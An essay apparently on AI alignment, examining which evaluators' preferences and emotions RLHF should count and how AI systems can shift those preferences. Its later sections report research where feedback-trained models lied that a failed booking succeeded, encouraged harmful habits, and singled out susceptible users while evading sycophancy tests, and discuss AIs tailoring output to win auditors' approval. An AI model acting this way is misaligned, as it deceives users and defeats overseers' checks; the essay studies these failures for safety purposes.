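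There may be a limit to how far developers should correct for an evaluator's strong feelings. Harsanyi wanted to exclude choices that people make rashly or in great excitement. Heath (1988) objects in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* that this exclusion makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. A developer who discards angry ratings faces the same objection, since a report can deserve anger. It seems reasonable to discount the anger only if it keeps the evaluator from seeing what the report contains.

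### How much information is too much

In Brandt's and Railton's theories, the person fully and vividly grasps everything relevant to her choice, which takes more than being told about a compliment. This creates problems. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that he might love caviar if he had an educated palate, but that giving him caviar now wouldn't benefit him. Similarly, an evaluator who knew as much as a specialist might prefer a dense technical report that would be useless to her with the knowledge she actually has.

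Railton therefore asks what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want. This *ideal advisor* could recommend the plainer report. But Heathwood notes that the advisor might also find her ignorance pathetic and wish her ill. Requiring the advisor to care only about her good would make the theory circular, because it would define her good as what someone who wants her good would want for her.

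Connie Rosati raised two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. One is that a person may not care what her advisor thinks. For example, a person who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy her advisor needs to understand how this hurts them. The advice may then mean no more to her than a chocolate lover's recommendation means to someone who hates chocolate.

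The other problem is that the advisor may be impossible. Fully appreciating a life of close attention to others takes a different personality from fully appreciating a life of determined insensitivity. Someone who could take on both personalities at will might have no character of her own left on which to base a preference for either life.

Sobel had made a related argument in 1994, although he later defended correcting preferences in general. Gwern outlines the argument in *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If an advisor experiences one life after another, the earlier lives will affect how the advisor sees the later ones. If the advisor forgets each life before starting the next, they will produce a series of verdicts from different points of view, with no rule for combining them.

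Several replies lower the standard that the advisor has to meet:

- Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to *full* information. A theory that asks what someone would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing could survive them.
- Gwern objects that Sobel's argument requires the advisor never to make a mistake, and that by this standard every moral theory would fail.
- Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her present motives. A woman who lacks empathy but wishes she had more would then have a reason to listen to an empathetic advisor.
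- Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the informed self can reasonably want her to want only things that it could reliably explain to her.

Shemmer's limit is a good limit for developers to adopt because it restricts them to corrections they could explain to the evaluator. The objections matter little when she is comparing two reports and lacks one or two facts, but much more if the AI advises people on careers or marriages, where understanding the options may change who they are.

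Harsanyi concedes that nobody can observe informed preferences directly. A developer who guesses them can easily mistake their own preferences for the evaluator's, so it is better to inform some evaluators and ask them again than to predict what they would say.

### Excluding preferences by their content

Some preferences look objectionable even when they are well informed. In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi proposed leaving sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the calculation of what is best for society. Ronald Dworkin proposed a wider exclusion that covers *external* preferences, which are about what other people get or do, but not *personal* preferences, which are about what one gets or does oneself.

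The choice of which preferences to count can change the outcome, as in an example from Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*. Mr A does not want to read a certain book, and wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. Suppose his wish to stop her has a strength of 3 and her wish to read it has a strength of 2. Adding the two favours stopping her, but she may read it if his wish is excluded as an external preference, meaning a preference about what someone else does.

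Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering *laundering* preferences. He argued that it can be compatible with respecting what people want, partly because they often hold back their meaner wishes when they speak as citizens.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng would also exclude some benevolent preferences. A person who would accept less happiness so that others can have more prefers something that lowers her own welfare. Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore such preferences about other people's welfare, whether benevolent or malicious. The total already includes those people's welfare, so counting her concern for it would count it twice.

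Laundering is hard to defend as an account of what is good for a person. Heathwood points out that someone could know all the facts and still want to torture kittens. One could say that satisfying this desire does him no good, but that assumes that some things are good or bad for people regardless of what they want. Excluding external preferences also removes too much, since parents benefit when their children do well and sports fans benefit when their team wins.

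Laundering makes more sense as a rule about what an AI should do. The developer can accept that revenge would please the user and still train the AI not to help with it. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) calls for such a non-negotiable floor and accepts that it would rule out a vast array of actual human preferences. But someone has to decide which preferences to exclude, and *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that even experts in ethics, law and medicine would not all agree on any current list of values.

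Dworkin's distinction also fits RLHF badly. Evaluators mostly judge answers that other people will receive, so a developer who removed every external preference would have hardly any data left. A narrower filter could depend on why an evaluator objects to an answer. The developer should keep an objection that the answer would help someone build a weapon, but should probably discard an objection that it treats a religion the evaluator dislikes with respect. This filter would require collecting evaluators' reasons as well as their choices.

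Laundering does not help with C and D, because enjoying a compliment harms nobody else. The pleasure therefore stays in, and D wins.

### Discounting preferences by their origin

A preference can be harmless and well informed and still come from a bad situation. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable to describe *adaptive preferences*, which people form by unconsciously lowering their wishes to match what they can get. Sen and Williams add that people under a severely oppressive regime may not dare to want freedom.

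Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme reached them. They also did not think of themselves as malnourished, so part of the problem was a false belief, which an informed-preference theory would correct. Adaptation is a separate problem only if someone knows what she is missing and still does not want it.

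A similar case in AI would be a man whose dialect voice assistants have always misunderstood. He knows that better speech recognition exists. But after years of repeating himself in standard English, he no longer cares whether an assistant understands his dialect, and he ignores this when rating them. A developer who trusts his ratings will build another assistant that misunderstands him. More information would not change his ratings, because he is not wrong about any fact.

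Every preference has some cause, so it is difficult to say which origins disqualify one. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad examine arguments that cast doubt on values because of their evolutionary origins. They conclude that such arguments raise problems even for stating what alignment should achieve. If a value were discredited whenever its cause did not track the truth, the developer might have few values left.

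Elster looked at how the change happened. He distinguished adaptation from learning, in which someone tries both options and comes to prefer one, and from deliberately training oneself to be content with less. A learned preference usually lasts when more options become available, but an adapted one tends to reverse. The developer can test for adaptation by having the man spend a few weeks with an assistant that understands his dialect. If he then starts to mark down assistants that do not, his earlier indifference was probably an adaptation. The test is imperfect, because he might instead have learned to like something new.

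Critics charge that discounting adapted preferences is paternalistic. It lets outsiders dismiss what poor or oppressed people say about their own lives, when those people already have the least influence. It may also be sensible to stop wanting what one cannot have. Nussbaum answered that governments should make sure people can have certain things without forcing them to take them. For example, a person who can get enough food is still free to fast.

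I think the same answer works for an AI. The developer can build the dialect option and let the man ignore it. His adapted preference is then no longer a reason to withhold the option, but he still decides whether to use it. The answer is less helpful when the AI has to choose one thing for everybody, or when building the option would take money from something people are actually asking for.

### Whether an emotion gets something right

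An emotion can count as grounds for evaluation either because the evaluator wants to have the experience or because it shows her something about the report. Her pleasure at a compliment could count as an experience even if the compliment is undeserved. Her distress at a callous report matters because it may reveal that the report is callous. How far a developer can rely on her distress to reveal this depends on what an emotion is.

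One theory treats emotions as judgements, so that fearing a dog is, or at least includes, judging that it is dangerous. If so, the developer needs no separate rule for emotions, because a fear that rests on a false belief should be corrected along with the belief. But fear can persist even when someone knows there is no danger. A visitor on a glass platform high above a street may be certain that it will hold and still be terrified. The theory implies that she believes both that she is safe and that she is in danger.

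A rival theory compares emotions to perceptions. The platform can feel dangerous to someone who knows it is safe, just as two lines of equal length can look unequal even after you measure them. The theory thus explains why fear can persist without assuming that the person holds contradictory beliefs. It would also give the developer a reason to trust emotions by default, as people trust their eyes unless they suspect an illusion.

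Michael Brady has argued that the analogy between emotion and perception fails when someone is asked to justify a judgment. "I can see it" is normally a good answer to why you think a car is red, but "I feel afraid" is a poor answer to why you think a dog is dangerous. A good answer would mention the dog's teeth or its growl. In Brady's account, fear keeps a person's attention on the dog and prompts her to look for such reasons, but does not supply them. Blaiklock (2023), in *Emotional Experience, Imagination, and Our Understanding of Evaluative Concepts*, also finds that one well-known argument about emotion relies too heavily on the analogy with perception.

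*Feelings and Emotional Evaluation* (2004) defends an intermediate position, that emotions are *felt evaluations*. These are feelings of what is happening in the body that have fused with a concept such as danger or loss, rather than beliefs. Similarly, when someone holds a stone, a sensation in the hand becomes a feeling of the stone's weight. Feeling an evaluation makes a person appreciate how much something matters, which merely believing it may not do. On this view, a developer who replaces a reader's grief with the statement "she judges this to be a loss" leaves out the feeling, and may therefore miss how much the loss matters to her.

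All three theories allow that an emotion can be right or wrong about its object. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warn against confusing this with whether the emotion is useful or morally proper. An emotion is *fitting* if its object has the quality the emotion presents it as having. Amusement can fit a cruel joke because the joke is funny, even if it is wrong to laugh. Fear of an exam may be fitting but useless because it makes the student perform worse.

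When a bereaved reader finds a report upsetting, the developer should therefore ask whether the report is callous, which is a separate question from whether she would be better off calm. Following Brady, the developer can treat her distress as a prompt to look for a reason. If she points to a sentence that calls her husband "the deceased asset holder", the report is at fault and the AI should learn from it. If she finds no fault and says that any report on the subject would have hurt, her distress is not evidence that this one is badly written, though it may be a reason to deliver the report at another time.

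A developer can sometimes learn from an emotion that evaluators do not feel themselves. Blaiklock accepts that people can judge something to be pitiful without feeling pity. Even someone who had never felt any emotion might apply such words correctly, but they would not understand why the emotion is appropriate. Blaiklock thinks that people who have felt other emotions can sometimes gain this understanding by imagining the one they have not felt. A developer could therefore ask ordinary evaluators how a bereaved person would reasonably feel about a report, but should check a sample of the answers with people who have lost someone.

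### Preferences about one's own states

People also have preferences about what they believe, want and feel. A religious believer may want to keep her faith and avoid sceptical arguments, confident that God would protect her if she ever examined them. She says no when asked whether she wants to doubt God, but yes when asked whether she wants to know the truth. If her faith is mistaken, an AI cannot satisfy both preferences.

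Informed-preference theories are hard to apply here, because informing her may destroy the state that she wants to keep. Her informed self might be glad to know the truth but would no longer have the faith. Shemmer's limit doesn't settle the matter either, since the AI could explain the sceptical arguments to her. A cautious AI would answer her questions honestly and not raise the subject uninvited. That respects both of her answers as far as possible, though it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that one should override the other.

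Someone can also want an emotion that she knows is unfitting. People who are sure that roller coasters are safe still enjoy them because they feel dangerous. An AI that removed this fear because the fear was mistaken would spoil the ride.

The opposite case is wanting to lose a desire. Derek Parfit imagined offering someone a lifetime supply of an addictive drug. The drug gives no particular pleasure, but she would wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, she should accept, because she would gain a strong desire every day and always satisfy it. Yet few people would accept. An assistant that makes its users crave praise and then provides it is a similar case.

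A popular solution is to count only the desires that a person wants to have. This solves the drug case, but Heathwood objects that it excludes too much, because some people never think about their desires and animals presumably cannot, yet their lives can still go well or badly. Parfit preferred to count what people want for their lives as a whole, but this has the same weakness, and it is unclear why a general wish should always override a particular one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) finds the same difficulty in AI alignment, where preferences exist at several levels and over different periods, and it is unclear which level has authority.

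People's preferences about their own mental states still help to separate a bias from a taste. In the experiment where the digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay, the behaviour is equally consistent with a bias and with a taste for paying amounts that resemble numbers one has just seen. Almost everyone calls it a bias, because hardly anybody who learned of the effect would want to keep it.

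The developer can ask the evaluator a similar question about C and D, which is whether she wants compliments to affect her choices now that she knows they do. If she finds the effect embarrassing and would rather be rid of it, that is a good reason to train the AI on C. If she says that encouragement makes the work more pleasant, that is a reason to train it on D. Her answer may be unreliable, because people may be reluctant to admit that they like praise, and it could change with the wording of the question. But it is new evidence that her choices between reports could not provide.

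### Standards that fit the AI's role

All these proposals start from the evaluator's preferences and decide which to keep. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong starting point, because people construct them from more basic values and reasons. An evaluator's preference for report C over report D is only a ranking. It does not show whether she preferred C because it was more honest, more useful or better written, so it is a poor guide to what she would want in a new situation.

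Adding up weighted features does not fully solve this, because it assumes that every value has an exchange rate with every other. A person choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may not prefer either option to the other, yet not consider them equal. As some evidence for such gaps in preference, *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

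Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person first judges the options by each of her values separately. She then weighs these judgements against each other as far as the situation allows, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she acts. In narrow tasks such as buying groceries, people usually do have exchange rates between their values, so a single score is good enough. The paper's criticism applies mainly to assistants that help one person with many different things over a long time.

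They also doubt that informed preferences can guide such an assistant. Information can settle a disagreement between a person's earlier and later selves if she has simply learned something, but not if she has taken up a new way of life, because then neither self is necessarily better informed.

Their alternative is to align an AI with standards that suit its role, and to have everyone with a stake in the AI negotiate those standards. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Evaluators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. Their judgements are then evidence about the standard the AI should meet. A good general assistant, for example, would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to her and refuse to help her harm others.

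The approach explains why the choice between C and D varies with the setting. A compliment adds nothing to a research assistant's job, so the AI should learn to write C. In a tutor for nervous beginners, encouragement is part of the job, and D may be better. The compliment is worth 1 to the evaluator in both cases, but whether that value is relevant depends on what the AI is for.

A role can also determine whose preferences count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users, when asked, say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories. Their answers fairly measure what users would enjoy, but the standard for the model might still give copyright holders a veto.

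People may not agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an AI can follow standards that people *would* agree on, and that disagreement does little harm when each group can run its own AI without affecting others. Where an AI does affect others, they hope that people will at least agree on minimum safety rules. They also expect people to agree more easily on principles than on how to compare everyone's preferences. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops the idea of hypothetical agreement for AIs with limited time and computing power. These AIs would use less demanding methods to approximate the agreement that people would reach through fair deliberation.

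Separate AIs are a convincing answer for matters of taste. Hypothetical agreement is less convincing, because it brings back the problem with informed preferences. Nobody can observe what people would agree to under ideal conditions, so whoever makes the prediction has a lot of power. Real negotiation avoids this, but Li warns that it burdens the groups that have to state and defend their values, and that the results will depend on whether they have the institutions to do it well, so groups without them could end up worse off.

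Another objection is that a role standard may only postpone the question. A good assistant is supposed to respect its user's values, so its developer still has to decide whether those values include the user's adapted wishes and liking for flattery. The standard narrows the question usefully for a research assistant or a medical tool, but much less for a general assistant, whose role covers almost anything.

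For that reason, I would use the role to decide which of the evaluator's states are relevant and then use informed preferences for the ones that are. A developer building a research assistant would train it to write C, and could let users switch on a more encouraging tone once they know that it is automatic. Someone who holds only one of these views would get different results:

| View | False belief | Passing mood | Lasting emotion | Adapted preference |
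|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | Corrects it only if it concerns the means to something she wants | Counts what she wants while the mood lasts | Counts what it makes her want | Counts it in full |
| Informed preferences | Corrects it | Discounts it if it distorts how the options seem to her | Counts it if it survives the facts | Usually counts it, because the facts may not change it |
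| Exclusion by content | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone unless it produces a hostile wish | Excludes malice and envy, and counts the rest | Counts it if it harms nobody else |
| Discounting by origin | Discounts preferences that came from deception | Discounts it if its cause has nothing to do with the options | Discounts fear or resignation that came from oppression | Discounts it, at least until she has tried a real alternative |
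| Role standards | Corrects it if the role calls for accuracy | Ignores it unless responding to moods is part of the role | Counts it if the role includes caring about it | Can guarantee a minimum that she has stopped asking for |

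## Handling beliefs and preferences that the AI itself can change

Deciding which of the evaluator's mental states should count does not stop the AI from changing them. An AI rewarded for approval can earn more reward by writing better reports or by making the evaluator approve more easily.

A model with fixed weights cannot distinguish changes in the evaluator from changes in the reports. Report D, which opens with a compliment, was worth 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 to her. Suppose that after a year of compliments she has come to depend on them, so the weight she gives to one has risen from 1 to 3. The same report is now worth 8. A developer who assumes that her weights are constant would conclude that the reports had improved by 2 points. The assistant can also change her beliefs. If its confident tone gradually persuades her to stop checking its work, her confidence in an unchecked report might rise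 from 0.5 to 0.9, which adds 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 to the report's apparent value.

Measuring her weights and confidence again would reveal both changes, but it would not settle whether to train the AI on the old values or the new ones.

### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports what small language models learned when trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the AI tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users gave bad ratings when the AI admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded encouragement.

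The AI still learned this behaviour when only 2 per cent of users rewarded it. It identified those users from background details in the conversation and behaved properly with almost everyone else, which makes the problem easy to miss. A developer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 per cent chance of seeing none of the susceptible users, and scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed.

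The remedies worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the AI stopped lying and started talking users out of the trip.

These experiments show that models can learn through training to find and exploit susceptible users. They do not show how many real people would reward such treatment, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward it. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters. The withdrawn GPT-4o update is evidence that real users' ratings can contribute to flattery, but it does not show that the model singled out vulnerable users.

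Exploiting a weakness is different from creating one. As evidence of lasting changes in people, *Constructive Alignment* cites a randomised study from before the 2018 American election, in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Facebook is not a chatbot, but the study suggests that a system people use every day can change their attitudes.

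### When the standard of judgement changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into mathematics. A *reward function* gives a value to each thing the AI does. In their model it depends on the person's mental state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each action can change that state:

(situation, mental state, action) → (next situation, next mental state)

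If an AI changes a person's beliefs or preferences, the same action can have one value before the change and another after it. A case is called *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best according to every mental state the person could reach.

In an invented example, an assistant writes the evaluator one report a day for two days. Each report can contain no praise, one compliment or lavish praise. Once the evaluator has received any praise, she craves it from the next day on.

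| Her mental state | No praise | One compliment | Lavish praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she craves praise | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| After she craves praise | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The total value of a plan depends on which of the evaluator's preferences are used to judge it. "Current" means judging each report by the preferences she has at the start of that day, and "later" means judging it by the preferences she ends up with.

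| Plan | Earlier preferences | Current preferences | Later preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No praise on either day | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One compliment, then lavish praise | −2 | 8 | 11 |
| Lavish praise on both days | −8 | 2 | 12 |

Each standard recommends a different plan with a different first report, and none of the six other possible plans does better in any column. Judging by current preferences favours a gradual approach, in which the assistant starts with something she will put up with and moves on to what she has by then learned to like.

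Most people would side with her earlier preferences, but that choice doesn't follow from the numbers. The same table could describe a good teacher if the praise were replaced with difficult exercises that a pupil dislikes at first and later enjoys. Carroll and colleagues say the same of their own examples, where attaching a different story to the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. So even complete knowledge of how a person's preferences would change is not enough to identify the right standard.

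### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give the AI:

| What judges the AI's behaviour | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Her preferences at each moment | Rewards the AI for making her easier to please |
| Her final preferences | Ignores what she wanted before the AI changed her |
| Her initial preferences | Can lock her into them, and can still lead the AI to change her |
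| The preferences she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve them |
| Her preferences at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural course alone | Often permits only inaction |
| The immediate effect of each action | Still allows influence that pays off at once |
| One privileged set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set |
| Every set she could reach, each of which must find the plan at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

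They conclude that each of these either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. They already assume that the developer knows exactly how the person's preferences change, so better measurement would not remove the difficulty.

Serving a person's initial preferences is on the list of failures, even though an AI that ignores all later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues explain this with an example adapted from Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to write, and once he is a poet he hates it. The AI changed his preferences as a side effect of giving him what he had asked for.

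Making the AI more short-sighted does not reliably help either. In another of their examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first dose of conspiracy content has a reward of −100 under his preferences at the time, and each later dose has a reward of +100. The AI's total reward is zero after the second dose and positive from the third, so a shorter horizon protects Bob. With clickbait, a longer horizon can help, because the reward is immediate and the user loses trust later, which only an AI with a longer horizon would take into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

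Existing methods already reflect some of these choices. Recommender systems that maximise clicks come closest to using preferences at each moment. RLHF for language models comes closest to using final preferences, because the evaluator judges an answer after it has affected her.

The last objective in the table, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most attractive, but the praise example also shows a problem with it. Suppose that inaction means writing no report, which is worth 0 to her in either state. One compliment on both days is then worth 4 by her earlier preferences and 10 by her later ones, so it passes. Any plan with lavish praise is worth less than 0 by her earlier preferences, so it fails. Both results seem sensible. But if inaction means writing a report without praise, only the plan with no praise at all passes. The answer depends on what would happen without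 the AI, which is hard to define for an assistant that people already use every day.

### Limits on how far an AI may change people

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran build on this framework. They accept that AI systems will change people and try to limit how the systems do so. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. Wants can pass in minutes while values may last a lifetime, but their mathematical model combines all four layers into one changing variable without giving each its own speed. They do model the AI's actions separately from the interface it works through, because designers and institutions control the interface.

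The AI then maximises its best estimate of the person's well-being within five constraints:

- *Inner coherence* limits the total conflict between her layers of preference.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied she may be with what happened, judged by her preferences at the end.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far her preferences may move from where they would otherwise have been.
- *Epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences do not grow, on average.
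- *Empowerment under uncertainty* requires the AI to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. This is the only constraint without a formula.

Bounded influence bears most directly on the problem. It compares her average preferences at time t with the AI and under a baseline:

distance at time t = d(average preferences with the AI, average preferences under the baseline)

Suppose the evaluator's weight on praise would have stayed at 1 without the assistant, but with it rises to 1.5, 2 and 3 in successive months. The distances from 1 are 0.5, 1 and 2, which total 3.5. The developer sets one cap for each month's distance and another for the total.

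Kanwal and Tran present the monthly cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far her weight has moved. With a cap of 1, the AI may move it by nearly 1 overnight, while a drift of 0.1 a month breaks the rule within a year. The use of averages is another weakness. If a developer averages across users, an AI that raises the weight by 5 in only 2 per cent of people shifts the average by 0.1, so the targeting that Williams and colleagues found would hardly show up.

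The paper reports no experiment and leaves open how to define the layers, how to measure distance, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. Kanwal and Tran call these normative commitments and argue for making them explicit, but they do not settle who should make them. The choice of baseline alone matters a great deal. They suggest comparing an educational AI with a human tutor, and concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose life is already heading towards addiction or violence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves from single users to whole populations, where people's social connections and changes in their environment also matter.

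People change their minds even without an AI's influence. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices across three to five sessions. The 404 people in the analysis gave an answer other than their usual one about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and did so more often when a choice involved more trade-offs. The analysis covered only the third of attentive participants who kept returning, so the general public may be less consistent.

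A developer who finds that 15 per cent of users' answers have changed after a month with an assistant therefore cannot attribute the change to the assistant without a control group. It is also unclear which changes an AI should follow. Some of the participants seemed to rely on fewer considerations as the sessions went on, and others varied at random. Keswani and colleagues think that an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but it cannot distinguish the two from choices alone.

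### Whether a detailed model of people is itself a hazard

To limit its influence on someone, an AI has to predict how its answers will change her, but the same predictions could be used to manipulate her. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue for this and other reasons that safety researchers should put more work into AI systems that do not model people at all.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about audits. Suppose a city asks an AI to design its transit system, and the reviewers like the design. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about the reviewers, their approval is good evidence that the design works. If it can also accurately predict what they will approve of, it may have tailored the design to get their approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which makes her mark weaker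 evidence of how well she knows the subject.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that bugs could do more harm in systems that model humans. A small change is enough to turn a system that predicts people accurately into one that manipulates them, and an accidental minus sign does more damage in an objective about human welfare than in one about solving puzzles. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might even be able to suffer. They admit that avoiding human models is difficult, since it is unclear how to give an AI a useful task without telling it something about what people want.

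Rohin Shah made a different objection in a conversation with Garrabrant, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. If people oversee how an AI reasons, it will learn about people from their feedback, so a ban on human models would also rule out that kind of oversight. Shah thinks the AI's task matters more than the source of its feedback, and that a system for physics needs to know much less about people than one for marketing. Garrabrant answered that feedback on reasoning carries information about people even when the task is physics, which Shah found plausible.

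Carroll and colleagues argue that leaving preference change out of the model does more harm than good, because the AI will change people's preferences anyway. An AI that cannot predict how an answer affects someone cannot recognise that the answer is manipulative, but it can still learn to manipulate. For example, a recommender system can learn that certain headlines get clicks without understanding people.

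This reply is convincing for language models, which have already learned a great deal about people from human writing and would keep that knowledge if the evaluator model were removed. The case for withholding information about particular people is much stronger. Williams and colleagues point out that paid evaluators are harder to target than users, because the AI usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. A developer can preserve this advantage by fitting the evaluator model outside the AI and keeping the weights for individual evaluators away from the AI. Developers should also keep some audits, such as checking reports against facts that the evaluators never saw, separate from both training and fitting the evaluator model. These precautions are incomplete, since an AI that trains against a model of its evaluators will learn some of what the model contains.

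### Training evaluators to fit the model

Developers can also change the evaluator on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people judge the way the learning method assumes, instead of improving the method's assumptions. Using a delivery game like the one in Knox and colleagues' study, they tried to get people to judge either outcomes within a clip (the summed-reward rule) or decisions (the regret rule).

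Researchers tried showing people each clip's score under the chosen rule, teaching them the rule, and rewording the question. For summed reward, they changed "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" For regret, they changed it to "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Intervention | Aiming for summed reward | Aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the scores | Judgements fitted the rule better | Judgements fitted the rule better |
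| Teaching the rule in the same game | Judgements fitted better, but the AI learned worse values from them | Judgements fitted better, and the AI learned better values |
| Teaching the rule in one game and testing in another | Judgements fitted better | No clear change in fit |
| Rewording the question | Judgements fitted slightly better | A small change that could be chance |

Displaying the scores is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the person's values. Teaching had the larger effect of the two practical methods. For the regret rule, this effect did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because working out regret tired people or because they already judged much as the rule predicts. In a version of the game that involved chance, one reworded question moved people significantly towards a rule it was not meant to promote.

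The groups that received teaching or a new question had only nine or ten people each. Each person also gave dozens of judgements, which the statistical tests seem to treat as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse values that the AI learned after the summed-reward lessons to that rule's known failure, in some cases, to reveal the best behaviour. Evaluators who follow a rule faithfully are helpful only if the rule reveals their values. Using both summed reward and regret may reveal more than using either alone. For example, summed reward shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

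Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. Their experiments could not test whether they succeeded, because the participants took their values from the game's payoffs. With real evaluators, it is less clear that one can be changed without the other. Someone who practises ignoring what happens after a clip may come to care less about it, and Dandekar and colleagues found with drivers that a short message about an AI's abilities can shift people's preferences. Explaining which question the developer is asking and giving accurate information about the AI both seem harmless. The developer should still compare trained evaluators with untrained ones on items where the rule taught in training should make no difference, because a gap there would suggest that the training had changed more than the rule.

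### Tests of acceptable influence

Both the AI and the developer can influence the evaluator, so both need some standard for when this is acceptable.

**Accuracy.** Influence fails this test if it leaves a person with more false beliefs. The epistemic integrity constraint is a version of this test, which Kanwal and Tran restrict to factual errors so that it does not settle moral disagreements. The test detects the false claim about the booking but misses selective truth and the compliment, which may be true and still create a craving.

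An assistant can mislead a user with evidence that is accurate but unrepresentative. Suppose a laptop has ten reviews, three of them good, and an assistant quotes only those three to please the user. The user will think far too well of the laptop. A developer can check for this by comparing the user's beliefs with those of someone who has read all ten reviews. This works well when there is a definite body of evidence. On a contested political question, people disagree about what counts as the full set of evidence and how much weight each part deserves, so whoever assembles it also has a good deal of influence.

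**Later endorsement.** The developer asks the person afterwards whether she is glad of the change. Lavish praise on both days passes this test easily, with a value of 12 by her later preferences. The conspiracy theories pass too, since Bob would be glad to have discovered them. Approval is weak evidence that the influence was acceptable, because the influence may have produced the approval. Regret is much stronger evidence that it was not, since regret appears despite the influence. The test improves if the developer first tells her what the AI did and asks again after she has spent some weeks without the AI.

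The **consent** test relies on the person's judgment before the change, so the AI cannot obtain her consent by changing her first. However, people may agree to a change they do not understand, and the test can bind them to a wish they have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to order fast food anyway. Refusing overrides what she wants now, and obeying makes her original request pointless. The assistant could have asked at the start how she wanted to be able to change her mind, for example by repeating the new request the next day.

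Requiring both consent and later endorsement is safer than requiring either alone, but it would block some good influence. Kanwal and Tran suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence, which is reasonable here. A tool that answers one question about a laptop needs accurate and representative information. A companion that someone talks to every day for years should also have that person's consent and face regular checks for regret.

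Consent can also distinguish the teacher from the flatterer, whose numbers were identical. The pupil may dislike each difficult exercise at first, but she signed up for the course to become someone who can do them, whereas nobody asked the flattering assistant to make her crave praise.
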